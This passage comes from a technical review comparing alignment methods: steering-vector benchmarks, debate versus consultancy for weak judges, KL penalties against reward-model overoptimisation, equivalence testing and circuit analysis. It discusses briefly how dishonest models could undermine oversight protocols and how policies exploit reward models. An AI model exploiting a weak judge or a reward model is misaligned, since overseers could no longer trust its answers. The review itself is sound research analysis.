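| ReFT-r1 | Adds a vector trained to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.543 |
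| DiffMean | Adds the difference of class means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a direction from a ready-made dictionary | 0.165 |
| LAT | Adds the main direction of the differences between random pairs of hidden states | 0.127 |
| PCA | Adds the main direction of variation among texts with the concept | 0.105 |
| Probe | Adds the weights of a linear classifier | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Adds a vector trained only to produce the concept | 0.026 |

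A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labeled data, to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. Researchers usually have a language model label each feature from the texts that activate it. The table leaves out a variant that picks the feature with the best detection score. This variant steered slightly worse than the ordinary SAE.

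The last seven methods in the table all steer by the same formula, h → h + αw, so they would make the same edit if given the same vector w and strength α. Their AxBench scores nevertheless range from 0.026 to 0.543, entirely because the methods differ in how they find w and set the scale of α. DiffMean and ReFT-r1, for example, apply the same operation but behave differently as complete methods.

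Two methods can have similar training objectives and still perform very differently. ReFT-r1 and the supervised steering vector both train a vector to make answers that express a concept more likely. ReFT-r1 also fixes the vector's length, trains it to detect the concept, and scales the edit during training by how strongly the text activates the vector. ReFT-r1 scored about 20 times as high as the supervised steering vector.

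In AxBench, replacing a difference of means with LAT, a reading method from representation engineering, roughly halved the score. This is plausibly because Wu and colleagues paired hidden states at random instead of using matched texts, so the differences also reflected changes of topic. Whether representation engineering performs as well as activation steering can therefore depend on the reading method, which neither name specifies.

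Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 had AUROCs of 0.942, 0.940 and 0.938, with no statistically significant difference between them. But their steering scores were 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543, so an experimenter who ran only the detection test might have wrongly concluded that the three vectors were interchangeable.

The choice of model also affects the comparison. At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 nearly matched prompting, scoring 0.633 to prompting's 0.698. On the larger model it fell far behind, scoring 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other, while prompting rose to about 1.07.

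### How later work changed the ranking

The low score for SAEs partly reflected how Wu and colleagues chose features, as well as the SAEs themselves. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a test on the same benchmark using features selected by their "output score", an estimate of how well a feature can steer the model. SAE scores nearly tripled. SAEs then scored highest among methods that edit hidden states at layer 31, and reached 90.7% of the best such method's score at layer 20.

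Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also changed the labels. They matched each feature to the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had given the posts on which it was active. They chose a separate strength for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA but stayed below prompting.

Their edit differs slightly from the one in AxBench. Instead of adding a fixed amount of a feature, they set its activation to a chosen value α. If z is the feature's current activation and d its direction, their formula reduces to

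h → h + (α − z)d.

When the feature is inactive on a token, z is zero and the edit is ordinary vector addition. If α is 300 and the feature is already at 20, the edit adds 280d, whereas vector addition would add 300d. The label "SAE steering" therefore covers two operations that are identical only on tokens where the feature is inactive.

The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting improved when Jørgensen and Hansen reran it with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have improved too.

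Other problems come from the score itself. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judging model gave some answers a zero for topic even though they clearly matched the intended one. The harmonic mean can also give two different failures the same number. A model that expresses the concept only weakly but follows the instruction perfectly gets 1.5, as does one that expresses the concept fully but only partly follows the instruction. Separate ratings, like those in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), would distinguish the two.

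*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists PCA, DiffMean and contrastive activation addition, another method based on pairs of contrasting texts, as methods that make a linear change to the hidden state. Such a list is useful for finding methods with related edits, but not for predicting their scores, since DiffMean did more than twice as well as PCA in AxBench.

### Debate, consultancy and answer-only judging

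Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises the studies from 2023 and 2024. Judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy when experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

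That is a weak baseline, since a judge who always believes such a consultant is right only half the time. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that a stronger consultant made judges less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed a fairer comparison, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues tested a version of it the same year. Debate's advantage also shrank when the judge could read the source passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gain came from debaters quoting evidence the judge couldn't see.

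Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both of these advantages. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The judge sees the problem and solution, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In the answer-only condition, the judge sees no arguments.

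The table gives macro-F1 scores for the labels on 976 programming problems, with Qwen3.5-122B as both proposer and critic. Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

| What the judge sees | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
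| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Answer and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Answer and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 points with the smaller judge but by only about 3 points with the larger judge, because the larger judge could assess the answer well without help. A simpler judging prompt raised the smaller judge's consultancy score and cut the gap to 7.3 points. The size of the gap therefore depends on the judge and the prompt as well as the two protocols.

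Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of them, including the one in the table, and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where debate won, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage. The judges also checked less once a critic joined. With gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. These differences may explain why debate helped in only some pairings, but with only five pairings this is still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

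They also added a second consultant, to test whether debate helps only because it supplies more argument. This changed macro-F1 by a non-significant 2 points on the pairing in the table, and lowered it by 5.6 points on a pairing with weaker models. So at least on the programming problems, a critic contributes something that another advocate does not.

### Collaborative disagreement resolution

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for debate. The researchers collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In their version of debate, each model had to defend its initial answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. In double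 consultancy, each model argued for its answer without seeing the other's arguments.

| What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Question only | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

On average, judges using debate were right no more than 50% of the time, which is the rate expected from a coin toss, since one of the two answers was always right. Disagreement resolution outperformed double consultancy in nine of twelve conditions, and debate did so in four. Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive protocols generally outperform double consultancy, but their figures support this only for disagreement resolution.

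Debate and disagreement resolution produced different results because the debate result measures how well a weak judge chooses between two models, while the disagreement resolution result mostly measures how well the models correct each other. Under disagreement resolution, the models ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always accepting the stronger model's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution, although a judge might not know which model was stronger.

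Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would undermine both protocols. Debate's inventors wanted it to work even when one debater argues for a falsehood, so this experiment leaves out the case where debate and a collaborative protocol are most likely to differ.

The two papers rank debate and double consultancy in opposite orders, but they use these names for different procedures. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic can agree with the proposer, while Jiang and colleagues' debaters cannot concede. In Elasky and colleagues' double consultancy, the judge labels each consultant's solution as correct or incorrect, while in Jiang and colleagues' version the judge chooses between two conflicting answers. The tasks also differ, since the judges could work through the programming problems themselves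 but could answer few of the expert-level questions alone. The shared name is therefore not enough reason to apply one paper's result about "debate" to the other.

Experiments with people show that two methods can tie overall but differ on some of the questions. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 participants to answer questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Everyone could talk to the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

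Suppose one group is right on 90% of the questions the model gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, while another group is right on 80% and 60%. Both groups are right 75% of the time overall, and so is anyone who always trusts the model. But the second group catches twice as many of the model's errors, which matters more for oversight than overall accuracy.

### Debate and amplification

None of these experiments compares debate with amplification, or with any other method that splits a question into parts for different people or models to answer. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

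This result is a reason for concern about both methods, because they rely on people judging small steps correctly. The experiment tests that shared assumption, so it can't show how the methods differ.

A direct test would give both methods the same model, the same questions and the same amount of human time. It would also need one group that works unaided and another that simply accepts the model's answer. Even then, the test would compare the methods' behaviour only with particular people and models, so neither a gap nor a tie would confirm or refute the theorems about reach, which concern optimal models.

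### Reward models with and without a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, and that adding a small KL penalty then prevented it without lowering performance. This suggests that the two methods are not interchangeable, since adding the penalty would not have helped if it did the same job as the ensemble.

The combination may also do better because the ensemble's penalty for disagreement was set too low and the second method added more of the same effect. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to increase the ensemble's own penalty and show that no setting does as well as the combination.

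Evidence about shared errors strengthens the case. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reported that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, because all the members can make similar errors. Raising the ensemble's penalty cannot fix an error that all the members share, whereas a KL penalty can limit that error if the answer is rare under the reference model.

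Xu and colleagues ran all four combinations of two safeguards in their tests of PET, which fine-tunes a single reward model to be pessimistic. They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise texts, and another language model compared these summaries with human ones. The table shows how often that judge preferred the trained model's summary, with the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

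| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The KL penalty raised the win rate by 33 points with the ordinary reward model but lowered it by about 5 points with the pessimistic one. Either safeguard alone prevented the win rate from collapsing to 7.2%, so on this measure each can substitute for the other. Testing only one safeguard at a time would not have shown that the penalty stops helping once the reward model is pessimistic.

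The two successful models have almost equal win rates, 40.2% and 40.8%, but they differ greatly in how far they moved from the reference model. One has a KL divergence of 9.2 and the other 114. A typical answer from the first model is about 10,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and one from the second is about 10^49 times as likely. The near tie also disappeared on another task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty scored 98.3 and the ordinary reward with one scored 91.8.

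The best-of-n results are another reason not to rely on one setting. The pessimistic reward model's win rate was 9.8 points higher than the ordinary one's with n = 16, but only 2.6 points higher with n = 128. It's hard to say whether the smaller gap is real, because PET's own win rate varied by 2.6 points across the four values of n, and Xu and colleagues give no error bars.

### What an equivalence test needs

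A difference between two methods is statistically significant when a difference at least that large would be unlikely if the true difference were zero. A non-significant difference may mean that the methods differ little, or just that there is too little data. Suppose one method answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 76 of a different 100. The difference is not significant, but this doesn't show that the methods are equivalent, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of the first method to 18 points in favour of the second.

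An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two methods differ and requires evidence that they perform about the same. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as negligible, and then has to reject both the hypothesis that the first method is better by at least the margin and the hypothesis that the second is. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

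The two pairings in which Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate show why the margin matters. We can calculate approximate 90% intervals from the differences and standard errors for these pairings.

| Models | Debate minus consultancy | 90% interval | Within 5 points? | Within 2 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | −0.6 to +3.4 | Yes | No |
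| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | −3.0 to +2.6 | Yes | No |

Elasky and colleagues describe their results as showing no benefit larger than about 3 to 5 points, which the data support. They do not claim equivalence. Anyone who picked the 5-point margin after seeing these intervals could make the equivalence test pass, so researchers need to set the margin beforehand.

The right margin depends on the use. A developer choosing the cheaper of two methods might accept a loss of 3 points, but might not accept it for a safeguard against rare disasters. Variation between repeat runs of one method is another guide. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a rerun of AxBench's prompting baseline on Gemma-2-9B scored 1.079, compared with 1.075 and 1.072 in the original, so a difference that small between two methods would be weak evidence that they differ.

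Showing that two methods perform within a narrow margin of each other takes a lot of data. If their true difference is zero, they have an 80% chance of passing a test with a 2-point margin when the standard error is about 0.7 points. The gpt-oss comparison had a standard error of 1.2 points, so it would need about three times as many problems to reach that chance.

Testing both methods on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed when the methods usually agree. If two methods are each right 75% of the time and answer separate sets of questions, the same test needs about 8,000 questions per method. If they answer the same questions and differ on only 4% of them, about 860 are enough.

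The experiment also needs a control to show that the methods have an effect at all. In AxBench, PCA and the linear probe had similar scores (0.105 and 0.098), but both were close to the bottom of the scale, and two unrelated vectors that fail to steer would produce the same result. With the gpt-oss models, adding the critic's opening to the bare answer did not detectably help the judge, so the tie between debate and consultancy there doesn't show that they help equally well.

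The comparison between a full debate and the critic's opening alone is more convincing. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, their scores differed by 1.3 points, and both beat answer-only judging by at least 17 points. In all three pairings where debate helped, the two versions also led to the same verdict on 94–99% of solutions. Similar averages would not guarantee this, because two judges who are each right 85% of the time could disagree on as many as 30% of cases.

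With a margin set in advance, this design could have supported a claim that the two methods are equivalent for judging finished answers. That claim would not extend to training, because rebuttals that don't change the verdict might still affect what the debaters learn.

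## What measurements inside the model show

Two steering vectors can change a model's behaviour by the same amount and still work through different parts of the model. To tell whether they do, researchers have to examine the vectors themselves and what later layers do with them. Two 2026 papers did this with vectors that different methods had found for the same behaviour. In both, the vectors pointed in quite different directions but seemed to have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, concluded that researchers cannot tell from the effects of steering which direction represents a concept. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that the vectors acted through nearly the same components.

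Both papers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

### The null-space argument

A steering vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from longer or shorter copies of it, would produce the same outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are not identifiable.

1. Adding a small vector αv to a hidden state changes the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities, by approximately αJv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the hidden state.
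2. There are non-zero vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Together with zero, they form the null space of J.
3. For any such vector, J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ change the logits equally.
4. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates and a single logit equals their sum, so the Jacobian is J = (1, 1). Adding the vector (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the logit by 1, and so does adding (−1, 2). The cosine between these vectors is −0.45, so two vectors can point more than 90 degrees apart and still have the same effect on the logit.

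The second step is the weak one because a language model has many more possible tokens than hidden-state coordinates. J can therefore have full rank, in which case its null space contains only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that most directions have very little effect on the logits in practice, but this would show only that vectors are nearly equivalent.

J also changes from prompt to prompt. If a second prompt has J = (1, 2), the vector (1, 0) still raises the logit by 1, but (−1, 2) raises it by 3. No non-zero vector is in the null space for both prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalence as having the same outputs on every prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in every prompt's null space. Their proof doesn't show that such a vector exists.

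Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space of J by measuring how hidden states vary across 200 prompts. The states varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But later layers may still respond to a direction along which hidden states rarely vary. For example, suppose the logit equals the first coordinate plus ten times the second, and the second is always 0 in ordinary text. Adding 1 to the second coordinate would still raise the logit by 10. The number of prompts also limits the estimate, because with one hidden state per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal variation along at most 199 directions in any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions they counted match the null space.

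### Whether the experiments support the argument

Their experiments cover five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed a vector v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, steered both models in a middle layer and had classifiers score the outputs. They compared sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treated sets as equivalent if d was below 0.2.

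In the first test they added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, so the addition made little difference. But they don't give the length of v. If v has length 10, the addition turns it by less than 6 degrees, and the behaviour would probably stay the same even if the model responded equally to every direction.

An appendix reports a test of a vector perpendicular to v and of the same length. This vector moved the logits 85–105% as far as v did in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all.

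Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 27–53% less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Geometry alone would produce a gap like this, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v with it moves √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector. If the logits were equally sensitive in all directions, adding the perpendicular vector would change them 1/√2, or 0.71, times as much as the random replacement. In Qwen this ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. It was lower in Llama, mainly because v had a larger effect there than a random vector did.

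Some results also exceed the paper's own threshold. In a test with prompts on new topics and in new genres, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but d divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance would normally make it smaller.

The most important test for comparing methods used PCA to find a second vector for each trait. The cosine between this vector and the mean-difference vector ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, while d stayed below 0.27. Venkatesh and Kurapath highlight sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19, and conclude that two vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions had equivalent effects.

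This conclusion holds only if both vectors steer the model. The comparison measures how much the two steered models differ from each other, but not how far each moved from the unsteered model. If the mean-difference vector raised a score from 0.50 to 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.2, d between that vector and no steering would be only 0.1. A vector of zeros would then count as equivalent to it under the 0.2 threshold. A weak PCA vector is quite plausible, since PCA scored close to the bottom of the scale in AxBench.

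The sign of the PCA vector is also a problem, because PCA finds a line and either direction along it is equally valid. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not say how they chose the direction. Flipping the PCA vector for sentiment would change its cosine from −0.54 to +0.54. If the vector steers the model, flipping it would also roughly reverse its effect, so the match would depend on an arbitrary choice. If the match remained after the flip, the most likely explanation would be that the PCA vector has almost no steering effect.

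The experiments therefore do not establish that two effective vectors can be nearly opposite. Another paper better supports the weaker claim that different vectors can have similar effects. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, then steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. They made two vectors from differences of means, one using the model's own answers and the other using templates. They trained two more, one towards text that mentions the particular hint and the other towards a general resolution to consider hints.

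On a general-knowledge benchmark, all four vectors increased how often Gemma-3 12B mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. In the smaller Gemma-3 4B, all four had almost no effect, so only the similar results in the larger model are informative.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that cosine similarity between vectors was a poor guide to the effects of steering. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one benchmark worked on others without aligning with those benchmarks' own vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different benchmarks aligned moderately, but steering did little on most of the benchmarks.

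### How to read a cosine

Whether a cosine is high or low depends on what we compare it with. Hidden states in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Even a cosine of 0.10 is therefore unlikely to arise by chance.

The upper end of the scale depends on how closely one method's directions match when it is run on different data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.82 between directions that one method found from two halves of a dataset. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a lower match in a speech model, where the "angry" direction from one group of speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the "angry" direction from a separate group and 0.60 with "surprise". If two methods found "angry" vectors with a cosine of 0.6 in that model, the vectors would match about as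 closely as one method's vectors from different speakers, but the cosine would barely distinguish anger from surprise.

Cosines can also be low because methods spread the same change differently across layers. *Steer Like the LLM* describes methods that add a vector at every layer. Their vectors had low cosines even at layers where the resulting hidden states closely matched those produced by a prompt. Vectors added at earlier layers have already changed the hidden state, so two methods can add different vectors at a given layer and still produce nearly the same hidden state.

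Two directions can have a cosine of zero and still not be independent. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that removing one direction can change how strongly another direction at right angles to it appears in later layers.

### Attribution patching

Cheng and colleagues examined the components that carry the steering vectors' effects. They treated a model as a network in which each attention head and MLP is a node, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. In Gemma 2 2B, 8,790 edges lie downstream of the point where they add the steering vector.

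Activation patching tests whether an edge matters. The researcher runs the model without steering, replaces the value on one edge with its value from a steered run on the same text, and measures how much the prediction changes. Cheng and colleagues measure this change with m, the logit of the token the steered model would predict minus the logit of the token the unsteered model would predict.

Patching thousands of edges one at a time would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the result from gradients. It multiplies the change in an edge's value by the slope of m with respect to that value. The estimate can be wrong if it uses the slope at only one point. Suppose m stays at 0 until a value z reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit. Moving z from 0 to 3 raises m by 2, but the slope at the start is 0, so the estimate would be 0. The average slope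 over the whole path is 2/3, which gives the correct 3 × 2/3 = 2. They approximated this average with ten steps between the unsteered and the fully steered hidden states.

They repeat the calculation at every position in a response where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens, and average the results. The highest-scoring edges that connect the steering layer to the output form the circuit.

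To check a circuit, they steer the model but hold every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that remains:

(m with only the circuit steered − m unsteered) / (m fully steered − m unsteered).

If m is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with only the circuit steered, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 85%. Cheng and colleagues used 85% as their threshold. For a mean-difference vector, about 10% of the edges in Gemma 2 2B and 11% in Llama 3.2 3B were enough to reach it. The edges outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect on their own.

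### Exchanging circuits

For each of these two models, Cheng and colleagues made three vectors that control refusal. The first was a difference of means. They trained the second to make example responses more likely, and the third to make preferred responses more likely than contrasting ones. When steered towards refusal with any of the three, the models refused 97–100% of harmless requests, compared with at most 1% without steering.

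The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits were very similar. Cheng and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in the smaller circuit. When they compared a smaller circuit from one vector with a larger one from another, the overlap was consistently about 90% or more. This measure can overstate similarity, because a 300-edge circuit contained in a 1,200-edge circuit has an overlap of 100%. Even so, the largest circuits they compared in Gemma contained only 14% of all edges, so a random smaller circuit would have an overlap of only about 14% with one of them.

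Two circuits can share most of their edges and still differ in the few that matter most. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector but let only another vector's circuit carry the effect. Most of the effect remained for every combination of vector and circuit, while random circuits with twice as many edges recovered less than 10% of it.

Two vectors can share a circuit even when the cosine between them is low. For example, suppose v = s + n₁ and w = s + n₂, where s has length 1 and does all the steering, while n₁ and n₂ have length 2 and no effect. If s, n₁ and n₂ are all at right angles to one another, the cosine between v and w is only 1/5, because n₁ and n₂ make up most of the vectors' length, yet v and w steer in exactly the same way.

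Cheng and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. They could set about 85% of a vector's coordinates to zero in Gemma, and about 96% in Llama, and keep most of the steering effect. The remaining coordinates overlapped across the three methods far more than chance would predict, with p-values of roughly 10⁻¹⁰ or less over much of the range. But a modest overlap can produce a p-value that small. If two vectors in Llama each keep 5% of their coordinates, or about 154, they would share about eight by chance, and sharing around 30 would give a p-value of roughly 10⁻¹⁰.

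Exchanging circuits is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured only outputs, so their results could have come out the same whether or not their vectors used the same components. But random circuits are a weak control, because a random set of edges may contain few complete paths from the steering layer to the output. A stricter control would use the circuit for steering some other behaviour, such as formality, at the same layer. If that circuit also carried refusal steering, the shared edges might be the main route by which anything added at that layer reaches the output.

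The three vectors were not fully independent either, because some of the responses used to train the second and third came from a model steered with the first. This may have made their circuits more alike. Cheng and colleagues also studied only refusal, added all three vectors at the same layer, and compared methods only in models with 2 and 3 billion parameters.

A shared circuit may also carry different signals. In Gemma, one attention head turned all three vectors into a signal associated with words such as "forbidden". Another produced a signal associated with words about harm, but only for two of the vectors. So the results show that the methods use largely the same components, but a component may not do the same thing for each method.

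### When steering vectors are unreliable

Comparing two vectors makes most sense when the behaviour has a fairly consistent direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, offers a way to check this. It tests Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about traits such as a preference for immediate rewards. Each steering vector is the average of 250 differences, one for each pair of contrasting examples.

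The thesis measures directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering moved the model away from the intended answer. Overall, this happened on about a third of questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

The link between directional agreement and effect size may come partly from the vector's length. If every difference has length L and the directional agreement is c, their average has length cL. With L = 10, an agreement of 0.8 gives a vector of length 8, and 0.3 gives one of length 3. The thesis mostly adds vectors at their original length, so steering is weaker on datasets with low agreement. Weaker steering would make the effects smaller, but it wouldn't explain why steering more often moves the model the wrong way on those datasets.

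The thesis also compares vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which differ in whether they include instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. For the same behaviour, the cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the low values, since on most datasets the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500. One cause is where the researcher records the hidden state. Some prompts end with the answer and others stop just before it, when the model is performing a different task.

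No kind of prompt was clearly best on average, and vectors from different prompts tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. This could be because the vectors do the same thing, or because some behaviours are easier to steer with any reasonable vector. On individual questions the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative, so the vectors do not all behave alike.

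### Ranking the tests

The table lists four ways to test whether two steering methods share a mechanism, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | The vectors point in similar directions. | Parts of a vector that do nothing can lower it, and related concepts can raise it. |
| Shared subspace | The parts of the vectors that matter most overlap. | An overlap can be far above chance and still small. |
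| Exchanged circuits | One vector can work through the components found with the other. | The components may be a common route for many behaviours. |
| Erasing one method's direction | The other method depends on that direction. | Erasure may damage something that every method needs. |

*From Behavior to Mechanism* shows how to run an erasure test within one method. The researchers found a direction associated with derailed responses, then projected it out of the hidden states at all 80 layers of a model. They did this separately for each half of their data. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. When they removed a random direction instead, 19 and 23 responses still derailed.

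A researcher can compare two methods by erasing the direction one method found while steering with the other method's vector, then repeating the test with the roles swapped. If each erasure stops the other method's vector from working, but erasing random directions or directions for unrelated behaviours does not, the two methods very probably rely on the same thing. This is stronger evidence than exchanging circuits because it tests whether the second method depends on what the first one found, while exchanging circuits shows only that the second method can work with the first one's circuit.

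A negative result is less informative. In the example with v = s + n₁ and w = s + n₂, projecting out v's direction leaves w with 80% of s, the part that steers, even though the two vectors steer in exactly the same way. The researcher would have to isolate s first, perhaps by starting from the coordinates that matter most to both vectors.

Erasing components avoids this difficulty. A researcher could steer with one vector while holding the other vector's whole circuit at its unsteered values. If the steering still worked, the first vector would be able to act through components outside that circuit, so the two mechanisms would differ at least in part.

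## What names, citations and wording show

Researchers have to suspect that two methods are the same before they can prove it. They find possible matches by noticing similar names, following citations or recognising a description, and software can now do some of this work. Comparing every pair of methods is impractical. For example, comparing every pair of the 447 papers from 2025 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" would take nearly 100,000 comparisons.

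### Jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists have had this problem for more than a century, because they measure traits with questionnaires that they can name however they like. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two measures measure the same thing because they have the same name. In 1927, Truman Kelley described the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two measures measure different things because they have different names.

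A jangle is the mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give the example of "grit" and "conscientiousness", since the statement "I finish whatever I begin" could measure either. Readers can make the same mistake when an alignment method is renamed. The word "debate" can lead to a jingle, the mistake of treating two things as one because they share a name, since some experimenters let the second model agree with the first and others forbid it. *Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists pay more attention to jangles than to jingles, partly because standard statistical tools detect redundancy fairly easily, and that they therefore risk merging constructs that differ.

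An embedding model turns texts into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (2025), Wulff and Mata used such a model to look for both fallacies in 459 personality scales, built from a public collection of 4,452 statements. They represented each scale's content by averaging the vectors of its statements, and computed separate vectors for the scales' names.

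| Candidate | Cosine between names | Cosine between contents | Pairs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jingle | Above 0.50 | Below 0.37 | 340 |
| Jangle | Below 0.25 | Above 0.64 | 164 |

The thresholds come from assuming that the collection covers between 5 and 100 distinct traits, and other thresholds would give different counts. Many of the jangles were also easy to find because the two scales shared statements, 3.8 on average, and only seven pairs shared none.

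Text similarity was an imperfect guide to how people answer. On data the model had not trained on, its predicted correlations between scales had a correlation of about 0.63 with the real ones, so they explained about 40% of the variation. Psychologists can use more data to test whether two scales are duplicates. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends checking whether both correlate equally strongly with outside variables. Head-to-head experiments serve a similar purpose for alignment methods.

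Wulff and Mata also tried regrouping and renaming the scales. With their main clustering algorithm, 150 groups gave the fewest fallacies (136 jingles and 18 jangles), compared with more than 500 in total under the existing names. They could not eliminate both kinds, because using fewer names tends to create jingles and using more tends to create jangles.

The same trade-off affects the names of steering methods. Wehner and colleagues treat "representation engineering" and "activation engineering" as synonyms. This avoids a jangle (two names for one method) but risks a jingle (one name for different methods), because methods that tune the model's weights then share a name with methods that leave the weights unchanged.

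### Similar topics and similar methods

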